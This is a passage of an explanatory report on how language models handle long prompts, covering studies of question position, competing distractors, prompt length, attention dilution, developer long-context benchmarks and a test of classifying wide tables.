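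Position can also have a different effect in tests on natural documents. In *MGAL*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed single sentences from United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and asked twelve models, including GPT-5, to choose the missing sentence from several options. Errors were most common when the gap was near the start of the report and became rarer towards the end, rather than peaking in the middle. But each gap called for a different sentence, so the gaps near the start may have been harder to fill regardless of position. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by moving the same passage around.

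### When the question stands in the middle

In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied the position of the question, which the multi-document test of 2026 kept at the end while moving the evidence. They placed a school arithmetic problem either at the end of the prompt or in the middle, with filler on both sides, and tested nine models with prompts of about 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens.

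The filler was of three kinds: neutral prose from Wikipedia and the news, other arithmetic problems with worked solutions, and other arithmetic problems without solutions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at 64,000 tokens, first with the problem at the end and then with it in the middle. A dash means that the researchers reported no result.

| Model | Neutral prose | Solved problems | Unsolved problems |
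|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 90 → 58 | 94 → 0 | 92 → 4 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 98 → 100 | 96 → 8 | 98 → 4 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 86 → 72 | 90 → 56 | 82 → 34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98 → 96 | 98 → 98 | 98 → 76 |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98 → 96 | 98 → 92 | 96 → 60 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | – | 100 → 68 | 84 → 30 |
| GLM-5.1 | – | 96 → 98 | 100 → 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | – | 100 → 96 | 100 → 82 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | – | 94 → 96 | 98 → 64 |

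Neutral prose did little harm to most of the models. The clear exception was Qwen 2.5-7B, the smallest model with a reported size, which lost about 30 points in neutral prose at both 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. MiMo-v2-Flash solved every problem placed in the middle of neutral prose but only 8% of those placed in the middle of worked examples. Prompt length and position were the same in both cases, so neither alone can explain the difference.

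The four newer models, in the lower part of the table, did much better on solved problems than most of the older ones. Three of them scored within four points of their end-of-prompt accuracy. But all four lost between 18 and 54 points on unsolved problems.

The wrong answers suggest that the models often answered a filler problem instead of the intended one. Among the five older models, 76% of the errors in the middle matched the correct answer to a filler problem, compared with 22% of the errors at the end. Some matches are coincidences, because the answers are often small whole numbers, but coincidence should affect both positions. With 8,000 tokens of solved problems, all of Qwen's errors in the middle matched the answer to the last filler problem, so the model was apparently repeating the last answer it had read.

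These models may have read the target problem correctly but answered another one because the prompt didn't mark the target strongly enough as the question to answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and write that interference from question-like distractors may describe the effect better than sensitivity to position. The equivalent in the loan case would be a prompt that places a request to assess one applicant among requests to assess twenty others.

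#### The test with a second copy

The researchers also repeated the target problem within the same prompt, placing the second copy next to the first, in the middle, or at the end. This table shows the results at 8,000 tokens for five of the models. Each model was given the type of filler that hurt its performance most, which was solved problems for Qwen and unsolved problems for the others.

| Model | End only | Middle only | Twice in the middle | Middle and end |
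|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 90 | 4 | 4 | 94 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 98 | 22 | 70 | 98 |
| Kimi k2.5 | 94 | 40 | 92 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94 | 80 | 94 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 68 | 72 | 96 |

Adding a copy of the problem at the end of the prompt brought all nine models within four points of their accuracy when the problem appeared only at the end. This shows that the models could still solve the problems and that the extra copy did no harm, but they could have ignored the copy in the middle and answered the one at the end. Zhang and colleagues point out that the added copy simultaneously changes how recent the problem is, how often it appears and how much it stands out.

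Placing the second copy in the middle separates these factors better, because it repeats the problem without making it much more recent. This restored Kimi k2.5's performance almost completely but did not help Qwen. Kimi's main difficulty may have been identifying which problem to solve, since a repeated question stands out among questions that each appear once. Qwen seems to have depended on recency.

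At 64,000 tokens with solved problems as filler, the copy at the end worked less reliably. MiMo-v2-Flash and Kimi k2.5 returned to within two points of their end-only scores, but Qwen reached only 84%, compared with 94% end-only, and GLM-4.7-FlashX reached 78%, compared with 90%.

#### How far the numbers can be trusted

Each percentage in these two tables comes from only 50 problems, so one problem is worth two points. For a score near 50%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 14 points. The researchers measured 27 drops with solved problems (nine models at three lengths). Only six remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons, and all six were at least 32 points. When they repeated one DeepSeek-V3.2 test with a different random selection, the score in the middle rose from 76% to 90%. A fall from 96% to 8% is certainly real, but a six-point difference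 between two models means very little.

Accuracy did not always fall as prompts got longer. MiMo-v2-Flash solved 22% of the problems placed in the middle of unsolved ones at 8,000 tokens, 76% at 32,000 and 4% at 64,000. Sampling error can't produce swings that large, so something about the prompts other than length must matter a great deal.

The researchers also tested multiple-choice science questions in prompts of 8,000 tokens. With solved problems as filler, all nine models scored 6 to 40 points lower when the target question was in the middle than when it was at the end, but only Qwen's drop was still significant after the correction. With unsolved science questions as filler, three of the older models scored 28 to 46 points lower than they did with no filler, even though the target was at the end. The filler questions had the same format as the target, which probably confused the models.

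### Developers' long-context scores

The companies that build the largest models have mostly reported results on two tests that are harder than finding one hidden sentence. One is MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution), which uses a long artificial conversation where a user keeps asking for short pieces of writing, such as a poem about tapirs. In the eight-needle version, eight of the requests are identical, but each gets a different reply. In the last message, the user asks for one of these replies by its order, such as the third poem about tapirs, and a program measures how closely the model's output matches the original. The other seven replies are hard distractors, and the model can identify the right one only by counting.

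When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it reported that the model scored 46.3% on a two-needle version at one million tokens. In September 2026, it reported scores for the eight-needle test in version 2 of the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on prompts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on prompts of 512,000 to one million. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% and 73.8% on the same two ranges.

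An average of 96.3% could still hide a position effect, which a score of 100% rules out. If the test asked for each of the eight replies equally often and all the errors fell on one of them, accuracy on that reply would be about 70%. OpenAI published only the averages, and it reported the best result from any level of reasoning effort, so a user who chooses less effort may get lower accuracy.

GraphWalks, which OpenAI introduced alongside GPT-4.1, fills the prompt with a list of links between nodes, each named by a string of random-looking characters. In the parents task, the model must find every node that links directly to a given node. In the breadth-first search task, it starts from a given node and must find the nodes a certain number of steps from it. If A links to B and C, B links to D, and C links to E and F, the nodes two steps from A are D, E and F. The F1 score falls when an answer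 has missing or extra nodes. An answer of D, E and G contains two of the three right nodes and one wrong one, which gives an F1 of 67%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, which the company published in June, gives these results:

| Task and prompt size | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents, 256,000 tokens | 99.96 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
| Parents, one million tokens | 97.5 | 83.3 | 58.5 |
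| Breadth-first search, 256,000 tokens | 91.1 | 85.9 | 73.7 |
| Breadth-first search, one million tokens | 79.4 | 68.1 | 45.4 |

GPT-4.1 had scored 19% on breadth-first search with prompts above 128,000 tokens, so models improved quickly in about a year. The comparison between companies is less exact, because Anthropic changed the wording of the search task and corrected a flaw in the scoring, while the GPT-5.5 figures come from OpenAI's own report.

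At one million tokens, Mythos 5 could almost always find the direct links to a node, but it scored 18 points lower when it had to follow links over several steps. Both tasks use the same kind of text at the same length, so most of that gap probably comes from chaining the lookups. A longer GraphWalks prompt also contains a larger network, a complaint Chroma has made about tests of this kind, so the fall from 91.1 to 79.4 doesn't measure the effect of length alone.

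Some recent releases don't report such scores prominently. The long-context section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, includes only ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled form and its documentation. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests. Anthropic argues that this task is closer to practical use, which seems right. But an agent can fail because it overlooked part of the documentation or because it wrote poor code, and the score doesn't separate the two. Zhang and colleagues looked for seven families of long-context tests in the main results that DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Moonshot and Zhipu published for their newest models, and found none.

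### Why some models still fail

Both 2026 position studies tested DeepSeek-V4. In one, the model's accuracy in English varied by 2.7 points when a document moved and the question stayed at the end. In the other, the question moved into the middle of unsolved arithmetic problems, and accuracy fell by 32 points at 8,000 tokens, 16 at 32,000 and 18 at 64,000. Since the model was the same, most of the difference presumably comes from what moved and what surrounded it.

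This also explains an apparent disagreement about reasoning. Li and colleagues describe models with extended reasoning as "nearly immune to position bias". Yet DeepSeek-V4 had its reasoning mode on in the arithmetic test and off in the document test, the opposite of what that claim would predict. Three of the four newer models in the arithmetic test reasoned before answering and GLM-5.1 did not, but their losses among unsolved problems did not divide according to whether they reasoned. Reasoning can help a model compare documents once it knows the question, but it would help much less if the model began by reasoning about the wrong question.

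The choice of model matters most when the surrounding text is neutral. Of the five models tested with neutral prose, only Qwen 2.5-7B and possibly GLM-4.7-FlashX retrieved information less well from the middle of a 64,000-token prompt. In the document test, the smallest model had the largest gap between positions in all four languages.

Accuracy follows the theoretical influence curves only loosely. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy in English differed by less than 7 points between its best and worst positions, even though Chowdhury measured a thousandfold difference in influence in Qwen2-0.5B, an older and smaller model from the same family.

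Neither position study tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos 5, so we can't tell from their near-perfect scores how they would handle a question placed among similar questions. The scores do show that dilution need not prevent a model from finding the right text, even at several hundred thousand tokens. The competing text in MRCR is also very similar to the target, and the theory of attention predicts the most trouble in that case. In the loan prompt, which is about 17,000 tokens long, having the income figure in the middle should rarely cause a frontier model to fail. The bank could easily reduce the remaining risk by putting the request at the end and naming the applicant.

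### What retrieval scores leave untested

A retrieval question describes what the model must find. In MRCR, the question specifies the type of text, its subject and which occurrence to return. NoLiMa removes the words shared by the question and the relevant passage, but each question is still about a single fact in the prompt. A loan officer who asks for a decision doesn't describe what to look for, so the model must work out that the surveyor's remark about the roof matters.

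Finding a fact is also different from using it. MRCR scores how exactly a model copies a passage and doesn't test whether it can draw a conclusion from it. A model can reproduce the right evidence and still reason badly with it, and controlled tests of length can isolate this failure. A perfect score on eight needles also doesn't show that the model could weigh 40 fields, because each MRCR question needs only one of the eight replies.

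Rules differ even more from the needles in retrieval tests. A prompt might say that a loan officer must confirm a letter before the model sends it. The model may quote this rule correctly when asked, but to obey it, the model has to apply it when it is about to send the letter, without being asked about it.

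## Controlled tests of prompt length against prompt content

Researchers disagree about why models often reason less well over long prompts than short ones. Some think length itself is harmful, whatever the added text contains, while others blame text that competes with the needed facts. If length is the cause, a bank whose loan prompt includes general terms and an old tax return would have to shorten the prompt. If competing text is the cause, the bank could keep the general terms and remove only the tax return.

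### Evidence that length alone does harm

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, split each of a set of short problems into evidence and a question. They put the evidence at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. One task lists the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three. The others come from the standard tests GSM8K (school arithmetic), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and HumanEval (short programs).

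In a separate run, the researchers asked the models to copy out the evidence and the question, and counted any deviation as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Mistral 7B copied 99% of the summation problems but solved only 2%, compared with 68% without filler. Llama 3.1 8B copied 97% of the MMLU questions both with and without the filler, but its accuracy on them fell from 63% to 39% when the filler was added.

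Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues also tried whitespace, which carries almost no information. In another version, they masked the filler so that the model couldn't attend to it, but the question kept the position number it would have had after 30,000 tokens. They also put the whitespace before the evidence, which left the evidence right next to the question. The table shows how many percentage points Llama 3.1 8B lost with 30,000 tokens of each filler.

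| Task | Accuracy without filler | Essays | Whitespace | Masked filler | Whitespace before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | about 96% | −85 | −48 | −50 | −20 |
| GSM8K | about 87% | −12 | −7 | −20 | −7 |
| MMLU | about 63% | −24 | −20 | −21 | −19 |
| HumanEval | 57% | −48 | −32 | −50 | −18 |

The masked version matters most for the theory of dilution because masked tokens get no attention weight, so the evidence competes with the same tokens as in the short prompt. On every task, Llama's performance still fell more than it did with visible whitespace. If the masked prompt differs from the short one only in length, this result rules out dilution as the main cause of these errors.

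The content of the filler also mattered, since essays lowered scores more than whitespace did for both models on all four tasks. On summation, moving the evidence next to the question cut the whitespace loss from 48 points to 20, so the distance between them contributed too. MMLU was the only task where scores fell by about the same amount in every version.

Larger models were much more robust. The researchers tested three, using only whitespace as filler, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 solved every summation problem at every length. This table gives their accuracy without filler and with 30,000 tokens of it.

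| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 → 80.8 | 82.4 → 81.4 | 68.3 → 65.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 83.2 → 89.4 | 81.9 → 78.0 | 86.0 → 84.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 95.3 → 89.3 | 82.2 → 14.6 | 90.2 → 85.4 |

The researchers ran each experiment once, and HumanEval has only 164 problems, so GPT-4o's drop there amounts to five problems. Gemini became more accurate on GSM8K. The only collapse was Claude's on MMLU, where its score fell below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Worse reasoning can't easily explain a score below chance, so the model may have declined to answer or used a format that the scoring didn't accept. The Claude figures also need some caution because the paper gives the version as 3.7 in one place and 3.5 in another. Its summation results for Claude exactly match Claude's HumanEval results, so this section omits the summation results.

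The copying test also has a weakness. It shows that a model can find the evidence when asked to copy it, but not that the model found it while solving the problem. This objection applies less to one published example, in which the problem says that x₁ is 100, x₂ equals x₁ and x₃ is x₂ + 46. After 25,000 spaces, the model correctly wrote that x₂ equals 100, but then concluded that it couldn't work out x₃ because it didn't have the value of x₂.

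#### Reciting the evidence first

Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which one model call copies out the relevant evidence and a second call solves the problem from that copy, without seeing the long prompt. On GSM8K with about 26,000 tokens of filler essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% when there was no filler, so the shorter prompt isn't the only source of the gain.

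GPT-4o gained less, at most 4 percentage points (from 68.4% to 72.4%, at 32,000 tokens) on a test with questions about a large set of documents. The remedy depends on the first call copying the right passages, and the researchers didn't report results for the two small models on this test because retrieval failures made those models perform worse. The remedy's success also can't settle the dispute about causes, since the second prompt is both shorter and free of competing documents.

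### Why masking is a poor control

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) repeated the masked test and added a comparison that the original lacked, with the same filler left visible. Each prompt contains a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends by asking for that code. The neutral filler is random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence.

With 32,000 tokens of visible neutral filler, the model Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code 96–99% of the time. With the same filler masked, it was right only 48–54% of the time. The masking itself must have caused the loss. Visible filler adds the same length and also takes some attention weight, so if length were the cause, visible filler should have lowered accuracy at least as much.

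The likely reason is that masking creates a kind of prompt that does not occur in training. The evidence might be at position 100 and the question at position 32,000, with nothing between them that the model can attend to. Models learn to use their position encoding on ordinary text, where tokens fill every position. The effect was much smaller in Qwen2.5-0.5B, even though that model is weaker overall.

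Liu reproduced the original measurement. On 1,000 MMLU questions, adding 30,000 masked tokens lowered the scores of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-7B by 11 to 18 points. The numbers are therefore sound, but they don't measure the effect of length or rule out dilution in a normal prompt.

Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 59.1% of MMLU questions correctly with no filler and 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of visible neutral text. The score fell to 53.9% with that text masked and to 36.0% with whitespace as the filler. Whitespace may do so much more damage than random words because thousands of consecutive spaces are rare in ordinary documents.

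Adding 30,000 tokens of the essays, which are visible prose unrelated to the exam questions, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score by 24 points. Liu tested visible neutral filler on MMLU only up to about 4,000 tokens and acknowledges that length may still hurt reasoning. Both accounts can therefore be right if neutral text does almost no harm to simple lookup but some harm to a small model's reasoning.

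### What rival statements do

Liu then replaced the neutral filler with statements in the same form as the evidence, which gave secret codes for things such as the mountain or the window. Liu drew the nouns at random from a list of 51, so in longer prompts some statements gave a different code for the river. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to 11–21% at prompt lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

The contradictions caused almost all of this loss of accuracy. In prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens, the five models tested were right 97–100% of the time when no other statement mentioned the river, and 25–52% of the time when at least one did. Longer prompts always contained a contradiction, so the experiment couldn't measure how similar but compatible statements affect accuracy at those lengths.

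These results are weaker evidence against the models than they appear, because nothing in the prompts seems to mark one of the codes as the right one. If a prompt gives two codes for the river, even a perfect reader can only guess. Liu measures loss in nats, where a loss of 1 nat means that the probability of the right answer has fallen by a factor of about 2.7. An even guess between two codes adds 0.69 nats, and one contradiction added 1.37 nats to Qwen2.5-1.5B's loss, so a large part of that increase comes from the ambiguity of the question. At 32,000 tokens, the prompts contained about 50 rival codes on average, so low accuracy there is weak evidence of how models handle a question that has an answer.

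Other tests add distractors, similar but wrong answers that a careful reader can rule out. Chroma put a sentence in the prompt saying that the best writing tip from a college classmate was to write every week, then asked models for that tip. The distractors included tips from a college professor and from a high school classmate. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect grew with prompt length. When they failed, Claude models tended to reply that they couldn't find the answer, while GPT models more often gave a distractor's answer with confidence.

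*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) kept the length fixed at 300 records, about 20,000 tokens, and changed only the type of record surrounding the one with the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made no mistakes when the surrounding records were unrelated or on the same subject. When every record followed the same template but described a different person, Claude's accuracy fell to 88.9% and GPT-4.1's to 96.7%. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 22 points.

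Surprisingly, names similar to the target's caused fewer errors. When the surrounding people shared the target's surname, Claude was right every time and GPT-4.1 was right 98.3% of the time. The researchers suggest that the first name was enough to tell the records apart. By this measure, a bank that lists fifty applicants in identical rows risks more errors from the layout than from two applicants sharing a surname.

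#### How closely attention follows the errors

Liu also recorded attention weights, and this is one of the few studies that compare them with errors trial by trial. For each model, Liu selected the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in the short prompt, then measured the average weight those heads gave the evidence in every other prompt. In 126,473 trials with prompts of about 500 to 2,000 tokens, the logarithm of the attention weight explained 35–58% of the variance in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of prompt length explained 2–8%. With prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, attention explained about a third of the variance in the two models that Liu reports in detail, and length explained 2–3%.

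The comparison is somewhat unfair because length varied only fourfold within each range, so it was unlikely to explain much. The bigger problem is that the evidence is only a correlation, since Liu did not change the attention weights to see whether the answers changed. If a prompt contains two codes for the river, a model that picks the wrong one will probably attend to it, so the weights may only reflect which code it picked. In prompts without a contradiction, where there was little loss to explain, attention accounted for only 2–10% of the variance.

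Moderate dilution did no visible harm in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The loss stayed near zero until the attention weight on the evidence had fallen to about 0.35, roughly half its value in a short prompt, and then rose steeply. All of these measurements come from a single artificial task and from models with at most 3 billion parameters, so the threshold may not carry over to larger models.

### Why the first few hard distractors do the most damage

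Suppose a prompt contains 100 target tokens and 10,000 distractor tokens. The target outscores easy distractors by a logit margin of 8 and hard ones by a margin of 3. If a fraction p of the distractor tokens is hard, the target's share of the attention is

100 / (100 + 10,000 × [(1 − p)e^(−8) + p·e^(−3)])

| Hard distractors | Target's share of attention |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.97 |
| 1% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.65 |
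| 20% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.18 |
| 100% | 0.17 |

The first 10% of hard distractors reduces the attention share by 0.31, and the last 10% reduces it by less than 0.02. Each step adds about 49 to the denominator, which is an increase of almost half at the start (from 103 to 153) but only 9% at the end (from 548 to 598). The share is a convex function of p, so it falls steeply at first and then levels off.

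In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) prove this convexity and then test whether accuracy follows the same pattern. Each prompt contained a question, one passage with the answer, and filler text. The easy filler repeats a few sentences about green grass and blue sky. The hard filler is made up of Wikipedia passages that a search system returned for the question and that were checked to make sure none contained the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

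| Model | 4,000 tokens, all easy | 128,000 tokens, all easy | 128,000 tokens, 10% hard | 128,000 tokens, all hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 76.0 | 55.5 | 29.0 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.5 | 68.0 | 45.5 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0 | 87.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93.0 | 91.5 | 84.5 | 77.5 |

The first 10% of hard passages caused 50% to 82% of the total drop in score, compared with the 10% expected from a steady decline. The share was smaller in some cases. It was only 22% for the largest model on PopQA, a set of questions about less famous subjects. In a prompt this long, 10% is still about 100 passages. The first ten or so passages lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on Natural Questions by only 1.5 points, but they lowered Llama 3.2 1B's by more than 20.

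The first two columns also show the effect of length with almost no competition. When the prompt was made 32 times longer, the largest model lost 1.5 points and Llama 3.1 8B lost 2, while Qwen2.5-7B lost 16.5 and the smallest model lost 20.5. Similarly, Du and colleagues found that on most tasks, whitespace hurt their small models far more than it hurt GPT-4o and Gemini.

#### Does attention explain the pattern?

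In the heads of Llama 3.1 8B that attend most strongly to the right passage, Gao and colleagues measured how far the attention logits of distractors were below those of the target. Easy text was about 7 to 10 below, and hard passages were about 2 to 3 below. The average gap between easy and hard text was 5.83, so one hard token receives as much attention as about 340 easy ones. When 10% of the filler is hard, it receives about 97% of the attention that goes to distractors.

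These margins predict a much larger change in attention than the measured change in accuracy. With 100 target tokens, 128,000 distractor tokens and margins of 8.5 and 2.5, close to the measured averages, the target's share of attention would fall from 0.79 with no hard passages to 0.09 when 10% are hard and below 0.01 when all are. Yet the model answered 62% of the questions correctly in the last case. The convex fall in attention explains why the damage comes early, but a model can evidently answer well with a very small average share, perhaps because a few heads keep a much larger one.

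The researchers also tried to reverse the damage by lowering the softmax temperature from 1 to 0.9, which should favour the highest-scoring tokens, but accuracy fell at every proportion of hard passages. This is weak evidence against dilution, because the change affected every attention head in a model that had only ever run at a temperature of 1. Sharpening attention has helped in another setting, where it let BlockSearch recover many correct answers.

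### Removing text from the prompt

If a few hard distractors cause most of the loss in accuracy, removing most of them should help very little until almost none are left. Gao and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B by shortening prompts of 131,000 tokens in two ways. In the first series, they removed only hard distractors, which made up 80% of the text at the start. In the second, hard distractors made up 20% of the text at the start, and they removed only random Wikipedia passages. Accuracy rose by about the same amount in both series as the prompts shrank to 47,000 tokens. The first series showed a larger gain only at 27,000 tokens, when hard distractors made up 3% of its text.

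The second series is hard to explain by competition alone. It kept all of its hard passages, about 26,000 tokens, throughout. If random passages attract as little attention as the easy text did, removing them should have raised the target's share of attention by only about 1%, yet accuracy improved. Gao and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of filtering comes from the shorter prompt. Alternatively, random passages may compete more strongly than the repeated sentences about grass from which the ratio of 340 to 1 was calculated.

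The researchers tried to isolate length by shrinking prompts while keeping the proportion of hard passages at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy rose at about the same rate in all three cases. But a prompt that is a fifth as long also has a fifth as many hard passages, and in the softmax formula the number of hard tokens matters more than their proportion. This test therefore can't separate the effect of length from the effect of competition.

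#### Removing only what the answer doesn't need

In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) ran a cleaner test on newer models. Many studies of shorter prompts cut out the middle, which can delete the answer. Arjmandi instead identified the text that each answer depends on and cut only from the rest. The main test was BABILong, which scatters short facts about people and objects through the text of old books and asks, for example, where an object is. The table compares the two methods when a quarter of the prompt remains.

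| Model | Full prompt | A quarter left, needed facts kept | A quarter left, middle cut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 28% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 43% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73% | 73% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 95% | 31% |

Cutting out the middle kept all the facts in fewer than 1% of the prompts, so the last column mostly shows that models can't answer without the evidence. When the facts stayed, removing three quarters of the prompt raised the two weaker models' scores by 8 and 10 points and made no clear difference to the stronger models. These prompts were fairly short, with a median of about 7,000 tokens.

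Arjmandi removed only links that the search could never reach from much longer GraphWalks prompts, with a median of 68,000 tokens. No model's score changed significantly. On MRCR, the test with several identical requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell 11 points when Arjmandi removed unrelated turns but kept the requests and their replies. Arjmandi suspects that the surrounding conversation had helped the model tell the replies apart.

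Chroma reports a larger benefit from shorter prompts. It asked models 306 questions about a user's past conversations, giving them either the full history (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Models from all four families tested did much better with the short version. Extended reasoning raised scores on both versions, but a gap remained. Chroma sells retrieval software, which selects text for prompts, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

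The comparison also changes several things at once, because the long version has more text, contains similar conversations and requires the model to find the evidence first. The gap therefore shows how much perfect selection of the evidence would help, but not which of these differences caused the errors. The gap was largest for Claude models, mainly because they often declined to answer. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates of two events, although it did.

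Chroma also found that all 18 models located a planted sentence more easily when the sentences around it were in random order than when they formed coherent essays. Shuffling keeps the text's length and topics the same, so neither can explain the difference, and the result supports neither side of the dispute. It is also puzzling because a sentence that interrupts a coherent essay should stand out. Chroma offers no explanation.

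### One fact or several

Most of the tests in which neutral text does no harm require only one fact. Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3-Next-80B answered 98% of TriviaQA questions correctly at both 4,000 and 128,000 tokens when random Wikipedia passages filled the prompt. Its accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, fell from 85% to 69%. Length alone doesn't explain this drop, because the model scored 90% on HotpotQA when repeated sentences filled the same 128,000 tokens instead of Wikipedia passages.

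*Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) reports a similar contrast at very short lengths. As prompts grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 30.5% on HotpotQA but only from 63.5% to 57.0% on SQuAD, where each answer is a phrase from one passage. The HotpotQA drop may simply reflect that guessing became harder. The method always keeps text that contains the answer but may drop the other supporting fact. With one short passage, a model could often still guess the answer because there are few candidates, but each added passage introduces more.

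Arjmandi's results for Claude Opus 4.7 avoid this problem because the needed facts are always present. When a BABILong question depended on one fact, the model scored 100% without filler and 95–100% with 32,000 tokens of it. When a question depended on two facts, it scored 90% without filler and 35–40% with 32,000 tokens. A score of 40% leaves plenty of room to improve, yet Arjmandi attributes the model's flat average to a ceiling. Removing three quarters of the text left the two-fact score at 35%, so the remaining quarter was apparently enough to cause the drop.

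Each of these scores comes from only 20 questions, but a gap of 50 points is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.5 averaged 93% across all the BABILong questions with the filler in place, so it must have answered most of the two-fact questions correctly. It had up to 2,048 tokens for its reasoning and answer, while Opus had 256. Having room to write down the first fact before looking for the second may explain part of the difference.

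## Controlled tests of how many features a model can combine

Language models are far better at finding one value in a wide table than at drawing a conclusion from many values. In long texts, Claude Opus 4.7 did worse when a question depended on two facts instead of one. Tables allow a cleaner test because researchers can add columns while keeping the task the same.

### Learning from labelled rows

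Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on classification, in which the model receives labelled rows of a table and must predict the labels of new ones. In a bank's table, for example, each row would describe a past applicant, each column would hold one field, and the label would record whether the applicant repaid the loan. The researchers began with 19 small tables, one of which contains credit applications.

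Claude answered in a single pass without tools, so it couldn't run code. The researchers also ran eight classical methods on the same rows, including logistic regression, which adds up the columns using learned weights, and nearest neighbours, which gives a new row the label of the most similar known rows. On the scoring scale, 0 is the accuracy of always choosing the most common label and 1 is the accuracy of the best classical method on the original table.

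Most of these tables have been online with their labels for decades, so Claude might have learned the answers in training. To check this, the researchers removed every example of one class and asked for the labels of those rows. The iris table, for instance, covers three species of flower. A method that sees examples of only two species can't name the third, so it should get all of those rows wrong, as all eight classical methods did. Claude labelled the missing class almost perfectly in the iris and breast cancer tables and often correctly in tables of wines and banknotes, so it must have known them already. The researchers dropped these four tables, along with four others on which no classical method did better than always guessing the most common label. On the remaining 11, Claude averaged 0.42.

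### Four explanations that failed

Garnelo and Czarnecki tested four common explanations for such poor results by changing one property of the task at a time.

| Proposed cause | Test | Result for Claude |
|---|---|---|
| The classes overlap | Move one class away from the other in five steps | About 0.4 even with the classes fully apart |
| Writing a table row by row hides its columns | Put the right label in one of the columns | At or near the maximum at most table widths |
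| Long decimals are hard to read | Round to 1, 4 or 8 decimal places | No change |
| One answer must label too many rows | Ask for all the rows, half or a quarter at a time | 0.42, 0.41 and 0.41 |

For the first test, the researchers calculated the average row of each class and moved one class along the line between the two averages, starting where the averages coincided and ending where the classes no longer overlapped along that line. Claude's score rose by only 0.09 per step, compared with 0.37 for logistic regression. Overlap makes the task harder for every method, but Claude still failed once the classes were apart, while all the classical methods succeeded.

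### Adding columns without adding information

A wider table usually contains different information from a narrow one, so comparing the two would prove little. Garnelo and Czarnecki used random projection, which replaces the columns of a table with new ones, each a sum of all the original columns with random weights. For an applicant with an income of 50 and debts of 20, the first new column might contain 0.3 × 50 + 0.8 × 20 = 31 and the second 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 20 = 47. Anyone who knows the weights can calculate the income and debts from 31 and 47.

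The researchers multiply a table X with D columns by R, a D × d matrix of random numbers, to get a new table XR with d columns. They set d to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to D. When d equals D, R can almost always be inverted, so the new table contains all the information in the original. A smaller d loses some information. A method that uses its columns well should therefore not get worse, on average, as d grows.

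The classical methods' scores stayed flat or rose by up to 0.012 per added column, while Claude's fell by 0.009. With about 16 columns or more, Claude did no better on most tables than always choosing the most common label. Random guessing would score below that baseline. If 70% of the rows have one label, always choosing it gives 70% accuracy, but guessing each label as often as it occurs gives only 58%.

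Garnelo and Czarnecki justify the method with a theorem about random projections preserving distances, but the theorem guarantees little for tables this narrow. Its standard form requires about 250 columns to keep all the distances between 200 points within 50% of their original values. The steady scores of the classical methods are better evidence that the information was still there. The figure of 16 columns is also based on few tables, because only six of the 11 originally had that many columns.

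A second version of the test avoids both problems. The researchers took 20 artificial two-column tasks whose classes form patterns such as spirals, rings or a checkerboard, and used random weights to spread the two columns over 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. Each new column is a weighted sum of the original two, so the table contains the same information at every width. The classical methods' scores again held steady or improved, while Claude's fell rapidly.

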